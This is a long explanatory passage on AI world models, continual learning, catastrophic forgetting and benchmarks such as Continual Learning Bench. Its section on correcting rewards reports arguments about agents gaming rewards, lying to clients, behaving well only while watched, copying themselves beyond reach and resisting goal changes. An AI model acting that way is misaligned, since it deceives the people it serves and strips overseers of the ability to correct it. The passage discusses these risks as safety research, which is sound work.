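The estimate can miss rare events. If one call in a hundred reaches the wrong site, there is an 82% chance that none of 20 calls will, so the agent does best to bet on that. It therefore opens the calendar even at k = 0, and the estimate comes out as zero. An agent with goals of this length doesn't need to distinguish a 1% chance from no chance.

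Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, later simplified the method so that it needs only choices between one run of successes and one run of failures. In the foreman example, the next call gets an answer with probability 0.35, while two unanswered calls in a row have a probability of 0.42 and three have 0.27. So a perfect agent will bet on two unanswered calls over one answer, and on one answer over three unanswered calls. These two choices alone place the probability of an answer between 0.32 and 0.38.

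Richens and colleagues also tried their method on a trained agent in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals no matter how much training it had, so it did not meet the theorem's condition. The probabilities the method recovered were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, like the bound in the theorem.

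The result does not cover an agent whose goals all end with the next action. Suppose the goal is to get the foreman on the phone in one action, and the agent can ring, text or wait. The best agent needs to know only that ringing is most likely to work. It would ring whether the foreman answered 35% of calls or 95%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, do not narrow down any of the probabilities. Planning several steps ahead makes the size of a probability matter, because the agent then has to weigh one uncertain route against another.

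### What the theorem does and does not require

The theorem implies that any agent that can pursue many long-range goals contains the information for a world model, however it was trained, so nobody has to add a model as a separate part. It does not apply to Brooks's robots, because each had only a few short-range goals, but it would apply to a robot with many long-range goals, even if an engineer could not point to a map inside it.

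Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, and they see this as a reason to build explicit world models, as LeCun proposes. This recommendation is less well supported than the theorem, because the proof applies equally to a language model whose weights acquired a world model without anyone planning it. Building one deliberately may still save training data or make the agent easier to check.

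The theorem also doesn't establish what the agent does with the information. A giant table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the condition, and a researcher could extract the probabilities from it, even though the table does no planning or prediction. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it.

Cifuentes drops the assumption that the agent sees everything, which is far from true in an office, and also covers agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two goals would always have at least half the best chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. The goals are about the real state of the world, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals are only about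 what the agent can observe, the result can fail. In a world where every state looks the same, an agent can be perfect at such goals without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the proof for worlds that are partly hidden gives the agent unlimited time, and that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that is proportional to both masses and falls with the square of the distance, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². His law also covers tides, falling apples and spacecraft, which Kepler's ellipses mostly do not. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that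 could predict orbits as Kepler's ellipses do had also learned Newton's law.

They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and recorded each one as a sequence of 1,000 observed positions. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions for solar systems outside the training data were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions match the truth exactly.

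The researchers then tested what the network could learn from a little new data. If it had already learned the masses, distances and speeds of the planets, it should quickly learn to calculate the force on a planet, which is a simple function of them. They trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they trained it to output the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then ran a program that searches for a formula to match the outputs. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the program was run on a comparison model that received the true masses, distances and speeds, it found Newton's law every time.

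Vafa and colleagues found something similar with Othello, a board game played on a grid of 64 squares. They trained several kinds of network on lists of moves from 20 million games. The networks' top choice for the next move was legal about 90% of the time. When the researchers trained one further to output the board itself, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one. The original training had rewarded only correct next moves, so the networks tended to treat two boards with the same legal moves as the same board.

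Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit failure to the form of the input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of space into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens start with random values, so neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than distant ones. The network has to learn which bins are close together, and it had done so only roughly. Liu and colleagues found that a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds in the network's internal map of space. The network therefore lacked the reliable distances it needed to calculate a force that depends on distance.

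Liu and colleagues then entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions the network could see. When it saw the last 100 positions, its internal values matched the measurements of an ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it saw only the last two, its internal values matched the force (0.999) better than the ellipse. Under Newton's mechanics, two positions in quick succession determine the next one, whereas continuing a curve works better with many points. The network that saw 100 positions also predicted better, because an error in any one point has less effect on a curve through many points.

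So the network with the long context did have a good model of planetary motion, but it was Kepler's. Liu and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient, and they expect that only a model of the underlying mechanism will stay accurate in situations far from the training data. They did not test this, and their set-up was simpler than Vafa's, with one time interval and a sun that always pulled equally hard. They also had to know what to look for, since they searched the network for a force physicists had already described.

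None of this conflicts with the theorem. The theorem does not cover the orbit network, which takes no actions and has no goals. More importantly, a world model in the theorem is a table of what happens next, and a network that predicts the next position almost perfectly already has the equivalent of that table. Learning Newton's law is a much stronger requirement, because the law is a short formula that generates the table for every solar system.

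If the network had to steer a spacecraft, continuing the old ellipse would fail, because each firing of the engine puts the craft on a new path. To reach a distant moon after several firings, the agent would need to know how strongly gravity pulls at every point along the way. This supports part of Mitchell's case for acting, since goals that involve interventions require knowledge that watching does not. But the agent could hold that knowledge as a list of values for one solar system, which would not help it in another. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, including knowledge of what causes what. An agent with tools can also write down its model explicitly, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote symbolic models in unfamiliar games.

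### The big world hypothesis

The theorem applies to a world with finitely many states and probabilities that never change. A large enough agent could learn such a world once and then stop learning. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that if learning how a domain works is infeasible, an agent is not guaranteed to succeed at goals that take many steps and will have to do some of its learning while it acts.

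Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton think this is the normal situation. Their big world hypothesis (2024) is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, so an agent may be unable to store the best fixed solution. It has to use an approximation that suits its present circumstances and keep revising it, which reinforcement learning researchers call tracking. Unlike Jaeger's "large world", a big world may consist of well-defined problems and still not fit into the agent's memory.

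Suppose a crew of builders works for thirty days at a site in town, starting 10 minutes late every morning, then for thirty days at a site across the river, starting 50 minutes late, and keeps alternating forever. A learner has to predict each morning's delay, but its memory holds only one number, so it cannot count the days or record which site the crew is at.

If the learner settles on one number, its average error will be at least 20 minutes. If it always predicts 30, for instance, it is wrong by 20 minutes every day. If instead it moves its prediction halfway towards the actual delay each day, its error after a change of site is 40 minutes, then 20, 10, 5 and so on. These errors add up to about 80 minutes over thirty days, or less than 3 minutes a day.

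The crew's routine never changes. A learner that could store two numbers and a calendar could work out the sixty-day pattern, be right every morning and stop learning. The one-number learner has to keep revising its estimate only because its memory is so small. Tracking also depends on the recent past being a good guide to the near future. If the crew chose its site each morning by tossing a coin, the tracking learner would be wrong by 20 minutes on average, no better than always predicting 30.

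A learner with limited memory sometimes does best to ignore part of the world. Leung (2020), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, studies a person who must guess which of N possible states the world is in, using a stream of unreliable signals and a memory that can be in only M conditions. A world is small if N divided by M is small. In a small world, the person ends up guessing almost as well as someone who remembers every signal. In a big world, the best method can be to ignore some states entirely, which leaves more memory for the others. For example, a manager who is confident of their own competence may do best to take it for granted and use all their memory to judge a colleague. The manager will then look overconfident, however many bad results follow. In Leung's model, the learner chooses its learning rule in advance and never changes it. A learner in a world that is too big may therefore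 need to choose what to ignore, as well as constantly revise what it has learned.

### Two criteria for a big world

To test agents on this problem, researchers need an artificial world that stays too big for them. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual tests of continual learning don't provide one. In a common test, a network learns to read handwritten digits, then has to learn again each time the experimenters apply one new random shuffle to the pixels of every image. These changes are more abrupt than most changes in real life, and a large enough network stops gaining anything from further size.

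They describe a learner by its state U_t, everything it carries in memory at time t. Its capacity c is the greatest amount of information about its past that the state can hold. Its error is the average gap between the probabilities it gives to the next observation and the probabilities it would give if it remembered everything. Then L(c) is the lowest error that any learner of capacity c can reach. Kumar and colleagues propose two criteria:

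- Extra capacity never stops paying off. L(c) should fall in proportion to 1/cᵏ for some fixed k. If k is 1, ten times the capacity always cuts the remaining error to a tenth, however large the learner already is.
- The best learner of any finite capacity never stops learning. In symbols, I(X_{t+1}; U_{t+1} | U_t) must not die away to zero, where X_{t+1} is the next observation and I measures the information that it adds to the learner's state.

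The crew of builders fails both criteria, because a slightly larger learner can master the routine and stop.

Kumar and colleagues also show that a learner's error splits exactly into what they call forgetting, which is losing information that would have helped to predict the future, and implasticity, which is failing to take in new information that would have helped. Losing information that will never matter again therefore adds no error. The one-number learner loses the town delay whenever the crew crosses the river, but this adds to its error only when the crew comes back. A learner that has stopped learning cannot forget, but it will have implasticity error if useful new information keeps arriving.

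Their example of a suitable world is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule is simple, yet it can carry out any computation that a computer can. The learner sees a small window of the row and has to predict what will appear there, although cells it has never seen also affect the window. When Kumar and colleagues trained neural networks on this task, the error fell with depth (the number of layers) in roughly the way the first criterion requires.

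### An agent inside its own world

Kumar and colleagues impose the capacity limit from outside, so a critic can always propose raising it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) removes the imposed limit by placing the agent inside the world. The computer that runs an agent is part of the world the agent is trying to predict, whereas standard theory treats the agent and its environment as separate, so the agent can in principle outgrow the environment.

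Lewandowski and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on the cells around it. Patterns in the Game of Life can work as a computer, so a pattern could run an agent. The agent would occupy a finite patch of the grid, so there would always be more grid outside it. They prove that such an agent can see only part of its environment, which has infinitely many states, and that some sequences of inputs and outputs are beyond its capacity.

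They then propose a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting, which they call interactivity. Take the agent's behaviour, meaning its inputs and outputs, over its next T steps. Its interactivity is

K(future) − K(future | past),

where K is the same shortest-program length as in Legg and Hutter's formula, and K(future | past) is that length when the program can also read the agent's past behaviour. An agent that always does the same thing has almost no interactivity, because a very short program describes its future anyway. An agent that acts at random has almost none either, because its past does not help to describe its future. If describing the next stretch of behaviour takes 900 bits from scratch and 100 bits for someone who has the history, the interactivity is 800. A high score needs behaviour that is complicated but follows from what went before. Lewandowski and colleagues prove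 that an agent's capacity limits the interactivity it can reach, and that more capacity allows more.

Since nobody can compute K in general, they replace it with prediction errors. The agent predicts its own future behaviour with two predictors, one that keeps learning and a frozen copy of it. The score is the frozen copy's error minus the learning predictor's error. They prove that an agent trying to maximise this score is limited by its capacity, and that if it ever stops learning, it does worse than it could. Greater capacity doesn't end the need to adapt, because the agent has to predict its own behaviour, which can become more complicated as its capacity grows.

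This proof concerns agents that seek interactivity, and its main conclusion is close to true by definition, because if the agent stops learning, the two predictors are identical and the score is zero. An agent with a different aim, such as arranging meetings, could stop learning without doing any worse if its part of the world were simple enough. Lewandowski and colleagues present the wider claim, that interactivity measures a capability for continually adaptive behaviour, as a speculative and philosophical thesis. They also guess that an agent able to sustain a high score could learn any behaviour with a lower score, including behaviour that earns reward. A proof of that would make the result much more relevant to useful agents.

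In their experiment, the agent saw only its own actions, and a policy network with many layers chose those actions. When the network could compute only linear functions, the agent kept its score up by producing a slowly changing wave. Extra layers raised the score considerably, and wider layers raised it a little. When the layers also included ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and let a network compute more than linear functions, the agent's actions lost all predictable structure and its score collapsed. ReLU units and others like them are standard in practical networks. Failure to keep adapting can thus come from the learning method even when the network is large enough.

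### Larger models, simulators and synthetic data

The big world hypothesis implies that a model of any given size would do better if it kept learning. This is consistent with further gains from building larger models. Language models have kept improving with size, and Kumar and colleagues based their first criterion partly on that finding. The proofs don't establish how much continued learning would help, so experiments have to measure it. One extra number and a calendar were enough to solve the builders' timetable completely, and plenty of office work may be similar.

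A bigger model does not help with facts that do not exist yet. Before Ms Lindqvist wrote that she doesn't do mornings, even a model with unlimited memory would not have contained that fact. Kumar and colleagues distinguish a world that is new to every learner, because something has happened that the past did not reveal, from one that is new only to a learner that lacked the memory to store the relevant past. Much of what an office agent has to learn, such as clients' preferences, prices and the names of new staff, is new to every learner, so the agent has a reason to keep learning whatever the size of the world.

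The formal results also leave open where in an agent the learning should happen. The state U_t in Kumar's criteria and the internal state in Lewandowski's proof include anything the agent carries from one moment to the next, such as a notes file. An agent with frozen weights that updates its notes is still learning by these definitions, so the proofs give no reason to change the weights in particular. They do imply that an agent with limited space for notes will eventually have to choose what to drop.

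Another reply is that agents can practise in simulators, where experience is easy to gather. That was enough for the programs that mastered Go, but the rules of Go define the whole game, so a simulator can reproduce it exactly. A simulator of an office or a street will always leave things out. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose, so a simulator need not be as big as the world. But somebody has to know beforehand which properties will be relevant.

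The same disagreement arises over synthetic data, which a program generates instead of people or sensors. Supporters see it as an unlimited supply of experience. Sceptics reply that the data can't contain anything that was not already in the program. The orbit experiments give some support to each side. Vafa's network was trained only on synthetic data, ten million solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law, yet it did not extract the law. More of the same data would probably not have helped much, because good predictions did not depend on finding the law. But Liu and colleagues, also using simulated orbits, got a network to represent the force by changing its input and shortening its context, so the law could be found from such data.

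It also matters whether the generating program is exact. An orbit simulator built on Newton's equations hardly drifts. When Liu and colleagues had a network extend an orbit from its own predictions, small errors built up until the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding a moderate amount of noise to the inputs during training greatly reduced this, because the network learned to recover from slightly wrong positions. A model that practises in a world it generates itself runs the same risk, but this result suggests that the risk can be partly reduced.

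For the architects, a simulator could generate ten thousand clients, including some who dislike mornings. Training on them might make an agent better at noticing a refusal, guessing the reason and writing it down. But the agent could not learn from them what Ms Lindqvist prefers or when she changes her mind.

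## Training experiments on networks that must keep learning

The office agent can learn Ms Lindqvist's preferences from her, but not from a simulator. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) propose that AI systems should get most of their training data by acting and observing the consequences. They grant that imitating people has made language models competent at many tasks. But human text doesn't describe proofs or materials that nobody has discovered yet. They argue that going further requires data that improves as the agent does, which the agent's own experience provides.

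### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton describe four changes. An agent would work in one long stream of experience instead of short conversations, retaining what it learns across months and pursuing goals that take as long. It would act and observe through computer interfaces, sensors or laboratory equipment rather than mainly by exchanging text with a person. Its rewards would come from the consequences of its actions. It would plan with a world model that it kept correcting, and might reason in some form other than human language.

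The change in rewards matters most to Silver and Sutton's argument. In much current training, a person rates an answer before anyone has acted on it. They want the reward to depend on the consequences, which can include people's feedback, such as what they say about a cake after eating it. The office agent's reward would then depend on whether the client turned up, rather than on whether a rater liked its email. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained on advance ratings can't discover anything better than the rater can recognise.

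Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, trying out proofs in a system that checks them. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

This is good evidence that experience can take a system well beyond its examples. But the system learned from human proofs first, and a proof checker gives unusually good feedback because it is always right and can be used repeatedly with little effort. Ms Lindqvist, by contrast, may take a day to reply and may refuse without giving a reason. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning mastered many games but never extended to open-ended problems with unclear rewards. They expect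 agents that use computers to handle such problems.

In a footnote, they define reinforcement learning broadly enough to include adapting within the context, so the office agent's note about mornings also counts as learning by their definition.

### Sutton's case against frozen weights

Sutton has since taken a stricter line, saying in Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026) that the term "continual learning" ought to be redundant because "all learning is continual". People and animals learn while they act, and he finds it odd that the AI field trains a model, freezes it and only then puts it to work. He calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough but estimates that fluent language makes up about a quarter of intelligence.

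The interviewers suggested that the weights could hold the skills everybody needs while the context holds what is particular to one user. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and co-author of the big world hypothesis, replied that context is useful but that the weights must be able to change too. He gave the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. No written note could replace that practice. The example is more convincing for skills than for facts, which a note can hold.

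In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company, and founded Oak Lab in Toronto. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that the lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that the long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts. Javed concedes that just holding a trillion weights in today's computer memory would probably use more power than that. Sutton thinks 2,000 watts may be feasible now and expects better hardware to cut that a hundredfold over ten years. Javed also expects the new methods to do worse than existing ones at first, which he thinks will deter large companies with products to sell. Other researchers have started companies with similar aims. Silver left Google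 DeepMind in January 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, and Fortune (2026) reports that Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI, wants his new company to build systems that learn continuously.

### Why a network forgets

A company could update a model's weights after every conversation today. Javed says this wrecks what the model had already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network with only two weights is enough to show why this happens.

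Take again the crew of builders who are 10 minutes late in town and 50 minutes late across the river, but let the learner know which site they are at. It predicts the delay as

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ is 1 every day and x₂ is 1 only on days across the river. After a month in town, w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0, so the prediction for the town is right. On the first day across the river the learner predicts 10 and the crew is 50 minutes late, an error of 40. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its part in the error. Both inputs are 1, so a step just large enough to correct the error adds 20 to each weight. The prediction for the river is now 30 + 20 = 50, which is right. But the prediction for the town has gone from 10 to 30.

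Weights of 10 and 40 would have given the right answer for both sites. The network could have stored both facts, but it lost the first because the update used only the latest example. In a language model, each weight affects a vast number of outputs, so correcting one answer can disturb many others.

One remedy is to keep old examples and mix them with the new ones. Another is to update on many examples together. According to Javed, the coding tool Cursor does this with the model behind its autocomplete feature, collecting data from many users and making one update from the whole batch. Changes supported by only one user's data mostly average out, leaving those supported by many users' data. Javed complains that someone who wants to teach the model one specific thing must "fight with 100,000 other people".

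Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", and the first part of his cure is to give every weight its own step size. If w₁ makes 1% of the correction and w₂ makes 99%, the weights after the first day across the river are 10.4 and 39.6. The prediction for the river is 50, as before, but the prediction for the town is 10.4 instead of 30.

The learner has to discover these step sizes itself. According to the abstract of Sutton's NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*, it does so by online cross-validation, which tests the current weights on each new example before learning from it. In such methods, a weight's step size shrinks if successive examples keep pushing the weight back and forth, and grows if they keep pushing it the same way. With equal steps, the river days push w₁ up and the town days push it back down, while w₂ only rises towards 40. The step size of w₁ therefore shrinks,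 which protects the learned value of the town's delay. Javed says nobody could simply apply this to an existing language model. The network learns its step sizes along with its knowledge, so training would have to start over.

### Loss of plasticity

A network could remember everything and still become unable to learn anything new. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) showed this loss of the ability to learn in several settings.

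The first experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The researchers paired up 1,000 kinds of object to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained a network on 1,200 pictures, going through the set 250 times, and then tested it on 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder, and the network was never retested on earlier ones, so forgetting could not lower the score. On early tasks the networks got up to 88% right. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, or worse, at every step size the researchers tried.

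In the second experiment, a network learned to recognise five kinds of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage, the researchers compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. The earlier training helped at first but hurt after 40 kinds, and by 100 the network was 5% less accurate than the one trained from scratch. Forgetting was again ruled out as the cause, because the network kept training on the old kinds as well.

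The third experiment trained a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, to walk. When the researchers changed the friction of the floor every two million steps, the standard learning method worked until the first change and then got steadily worse. When the friction stayed the same, the ant improved for about three million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after twenty million it was failing every attempt. So a learner can lose plasticity even when the world doesn't change, because its own changing behaviour keeps altering the data it receives.

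In the failing networks, many units (simple elements that each combine their inputs into one output) had become dormant, giving almost no output whatever the input. Others had become near copies of one another. The weights had often grown large, which makes them slow to change direction. Adam, dropout and normalisation, three popular techniques for improving training, made the problem worse.

These networks were small compared with language models. Dohare and colleagues wrote that a systematic study of large models was impossible because a single training run cost millions of dollars. They also found that the loss of learning ability may not appear when there are only a few tasks. In an experiment with scrambled pictures of digits, the loss was worst in the smallest networks, but the largest also showed some.

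### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues traced the trouble to the start of training. A new network has small random weights, so its units are all different and some happen to be useful for whatever comes next. Ordinary training uses up that variety and never replaces it. Their algorithm, continual backpropagation, adds a little more of it all the time:

1. The network makes a prediction, measures the error and adjusts its weights by gradient descent, as usual.
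2. Each hidden unit gets a usefulness score, u. The new score is 0.99 times the old one plus 0.01 times |h| · Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the sum runs over the weights on its outgoing connections. A unit that is always silent, or that the next layer ignores, drifts towards zero.
3. Units younger than a set age, such as 1,000 updates, are exempt from replacement.
4. Among the older units, a tiny fraction is due for replacement at each update. In the experiment with 100 kinds of picture the fraction was 0.00001, and the last layer had 512 units. That comes to 0.00512 units per update, or one unit about every 200 updates.
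5. When a whole unit is due, the algorithm picks the one with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero.

Because the new unit's outgoing weights are zero, it doesn't change what the network has already learned. Its score is also zero, so the algorithm would immediately replace it again without the exemption in step 3. The exemption gives gradient descent time to make the unit useful.

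With this addition the networks kept their ability to learn through 5,000 picture tasks and all 100 kinds of picture. The ant also kept improving for 50 million steps, but the researchers had to add a slight penalty on large weights to make the method reliable. On the picture tasks, ordinary training with the penalty alone kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks, though less than continual backpropagation did. In the ant, the penalty alone made the weights so small that the robot could not settle on a good way of walking.

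These experiments were all designed to exclude forgetting, so none tested whether continual backpropagation prevents it. Sutton's claim of a cure therefore depends on combining continual backpropagation with separate step sizes, and he says Oak Lab's task for the next couple of years is to make the two work together.

### Updating language models after release

Other researchers have updated ordinary language models with ordinary methods. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) further trained six open models of one to eight billion weights on educational web pages crawled after each model's original training data ended. They then tested the models on questions drawn from daily news. On events after the old cutoff, five of the six improved, with an average gain of 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five of the six also improved on events before the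 cutoff, by an average of 0.027. Average scores on thirteen general tests changed by no more than 0.01.

Catastrophic forgetting is therefore avoidable in practice, at least on this schedule. The main reason is probably that the models saw a good deal of old material again, much as if old examples had been mixed in deliberately, since only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in each crawl were new. The averages also combine gains and losses. On true-or-false questions about events before the cutoff, the most improved model, OLMo 2 with seven billion weights, changed 26% of its answers from wrong to right and 9% from right to wrong.

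However, the models gained almost as much on questions from articles published after the new training data ended, which they could not have read. Part of the gain may therefore come from fresher background knowledge rather than from learning particular facts. Models that had seen more text per weight in their original training tended to learn less from the new text. That resembles loss of plasticity, but the models differed in other ways too, and one did not follow the pattern.

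Öncel and colleagues updated their models with billions of tokens. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained in one fact at a time, which is closer to what the office agent would need. They invented twenty facts, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and trained them one after another into Qwen3, an open model with four billion weights. Then they asked new questions about the first nineteen. The model answered 1% correctly when they had trained each fact by repeating the same statement, and 46% when they had used 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions and consequences.

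They then varied how they trained an early fact and the ten facts that followed it. How they trained the early fact made no clear difference. The model could still answer 8% or 9% of the questions about it when the later facts came as repeated statements, and 44% to 48% when they came as varied examples. Repetition apparently damages what the model has already learned, perhaps because it changes the weights more. Even when a model failed every question about a fact, the statement of that fact typically kept about 69% of the probability it had gained from training. In most of the wrong answers, the model used a fact it had learned later, as if the old one were still stored but hard to reach.

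After training on twenty facts with varied examples, the model's average score on a set of mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81% to 62%. When an invented fact was placed in the prompt, as a notes file would allow, the original model answered 83% of the questions that required using it. Models with the fact trained into their weights answered about 46%. The invented facts contradicted what the model already knew, which probably makes them harder to learn than a client's preferences. Still, for single facts, current weight updates work much worse than adding a line of text to the prompt.

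### New domains and facts that change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares updating the text around a model with updating its weights, under several kinds of change. It separates change in space, where the model meets a new domain, from change in time, where the task stays the same but the facts change. The researchers tested eight methods on a Qwen3 model with eight billion weights. Some methods rewrote the model's instructions without changing its weights, while others used reinforcement learning. In self-distillation, the model learned new material while its previous version served as a teacher and pulled it towards its earlier answers.

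| Kind of change | Test | What worked | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New domains | Tool use, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting score on all three | An optimised prompt gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it |
| Facts that change | 500 altered Wikipedia facts at a time, with unaltered ones as a check | Reinforcement learning picked up some changes and kept the rest | Self-distillation's score on unaltered facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
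| Slow, noisy trends | Predicting share prices from company reports, 2015 to 2020 | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years, where guessing gives 50% | Reinforcement learning got worse, because chance affected the rewards |
| Changes the agent itself makes | Chains of tasks in an email program | A written playbook and further training both helped | Success was close to zero for chains of ten steps |

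The pull towards earlier answers explains why self-distillation did well in some rows and badly in another. It protects knowledge that is still true, but it makes it harder for the model to give up a belief. The researchers call this failure "catastrophic memorizing". An agent that learns for years would need to keep its knowledge of contracts while dropping last year's price list.

The researchers conclude that prompts alone are not enough in most of these settings. The evidence is weaker for changing facts, where the optimised prompt learned the altered facts better than any weight update did, though it also damaged some unaltered ones. None of the eight methods was a searchable store of notes, which an office agent would normally use for prices and preferences. All the scores come from small models working without extended reasoning, mostly the one with eight billion weights, and larger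 models may behave differently. The email tasks give stronger evidence for changing the weights. The eight-billion-weight model failed every chain of three or more steps before training, but completed 40% of the three-step chains after training on a stronger model's successful attempts.

### Correcting a reward while the agent learns

An agent that learns from consequences may learn to get the reward in a way nobody wanted. Silver and Sutton admit that agents acting alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene, but they also claim a safety benefit. In their sketch, the reward function is a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs a number. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user's satisfaction then adjusts that network, so feedback keeps correcting the reward the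 agent pursues. They argue that in the well-known thought experiment where an AI turns the whole Earth into paperclips, signs of human concern would change the reward long before that point. They add that, as with goals people set each other, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

Steven Byrnes, who works on giving reinforcement learning systems goals their designers would endorse, published an objection in 2025. Byrnes agrees that learning from experience will produce superhuman agents, but argues that an agent rewarded for heart rate and steps might do best by forcing the user to exercise, and that a designer who rules this out will leave another loophole. Adjusting the mixture of reward signals doesn't help if every available mixture would lead a capable enough agent to do harm.

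Byrnes also argues that correction works only up to a point. Today developers notice bad behaviour, edit the reward and train again. An agent that plans well enough would foresee this and treat it as an obstacle. It might behave well while people were watching, then copy itself somewhere they couldn't reach, when it would be too late to correct it. The right reward also doesn't guarantee the right goal. People who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts are turning down a reward they know they would get, and an artificial agent could likewise come to resist changes to its existing goals. Byrnes thinks today's language models are less exposed to these problems because most of their behaviour comes from imitating people. A follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that agents that learn mainly by reinforcement are also likely to cause trouble because programmers write reward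 functions in code, not ordinary language. That applies only partly to Silver and Sutton's sketch, where the user can state a goal in words and a network turns it into a reward.

The two sides differ mainly over whether people will still be able to correct agents when it matters most. Suppose the architects reward their agent for accepted meetings, and it starts falsely telling clients that two o'clock is the last free slot. Somebody will complain, and the architects can change the reward. Byrnes expects such corrections to keep working for a good while. The objection is about agents that pursue long-range goals and can outplan the people correcting them. Silver and Sutton aim to build agents with such goals and superhuman abilities, but neither side has experiments on agents like that. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, but says nobody has found one yet.

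## Benchmarks of whether agents improve with experience

Silver and Sutton want agents that learn for months from the results of their own work. Agents with fixed weights can only store what they learn on the job as text, and in 2026 several research groups measured how much that text helps.

Most benchmarks give an agent one problem at a time and wipe its memory in between, so the agent cannot improve. Letting it keep its memory across the same problems would not reveal much more. Parth Asawa, who leads Continual Learning Bench, gives the example of a mathematics exam, where solving the first problem hardly helps with the second because they have nothing in common to learn (talk reproduced in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, 2026). The benchmark, from June 2026, is a set of tests in which earlier problems should help with later ones.

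### Forty questions about one database

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six tasks, each a sequence of 12 to 120 related problems, for a total of 301 problems. The problems in a task share hidden structure that a model can't know from its training but can learn by working through them. Two or three specialists checked whether each task was realistic and whether experience should improve performance on it.

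In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar collection of Amazon products and reviews, such as how many purchases in the electronics group are verified. The column names are cryptic, and electronics prices are in cents while other prices are in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before each answer. A right answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that remembers where the electronics reviews are, and that the column "vrf" marks verified purchases, can answer after one query and score 0.93.

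After question 20, the researchers migrate the database by adding a new price column beside the old one, splitting some dates into year and month, and renaming a table. Part of what the agent has learned is then wrong.

Each system goes through the questions twice. The first time it can keep whatever it likes from one question to the next. The second time the researchers wipe its memory after every question. The difference in reward is the gain, which measures what the history contributed whatever the model's ability. To compare tasks with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the most the system could have gained:

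normalized gain = (r_history − r_wiped) / (r_max − r_wiped),

where each r is an average reward per problem and r_max is the highest possible. Claude Code running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 22.053 points over the 40 questions with its history and 8.200 without it. The averages are 0.5513 and 0.2050, and the maximum is 1, so the normalized gain is 0.3463 / 0.7950, or 43.6%.

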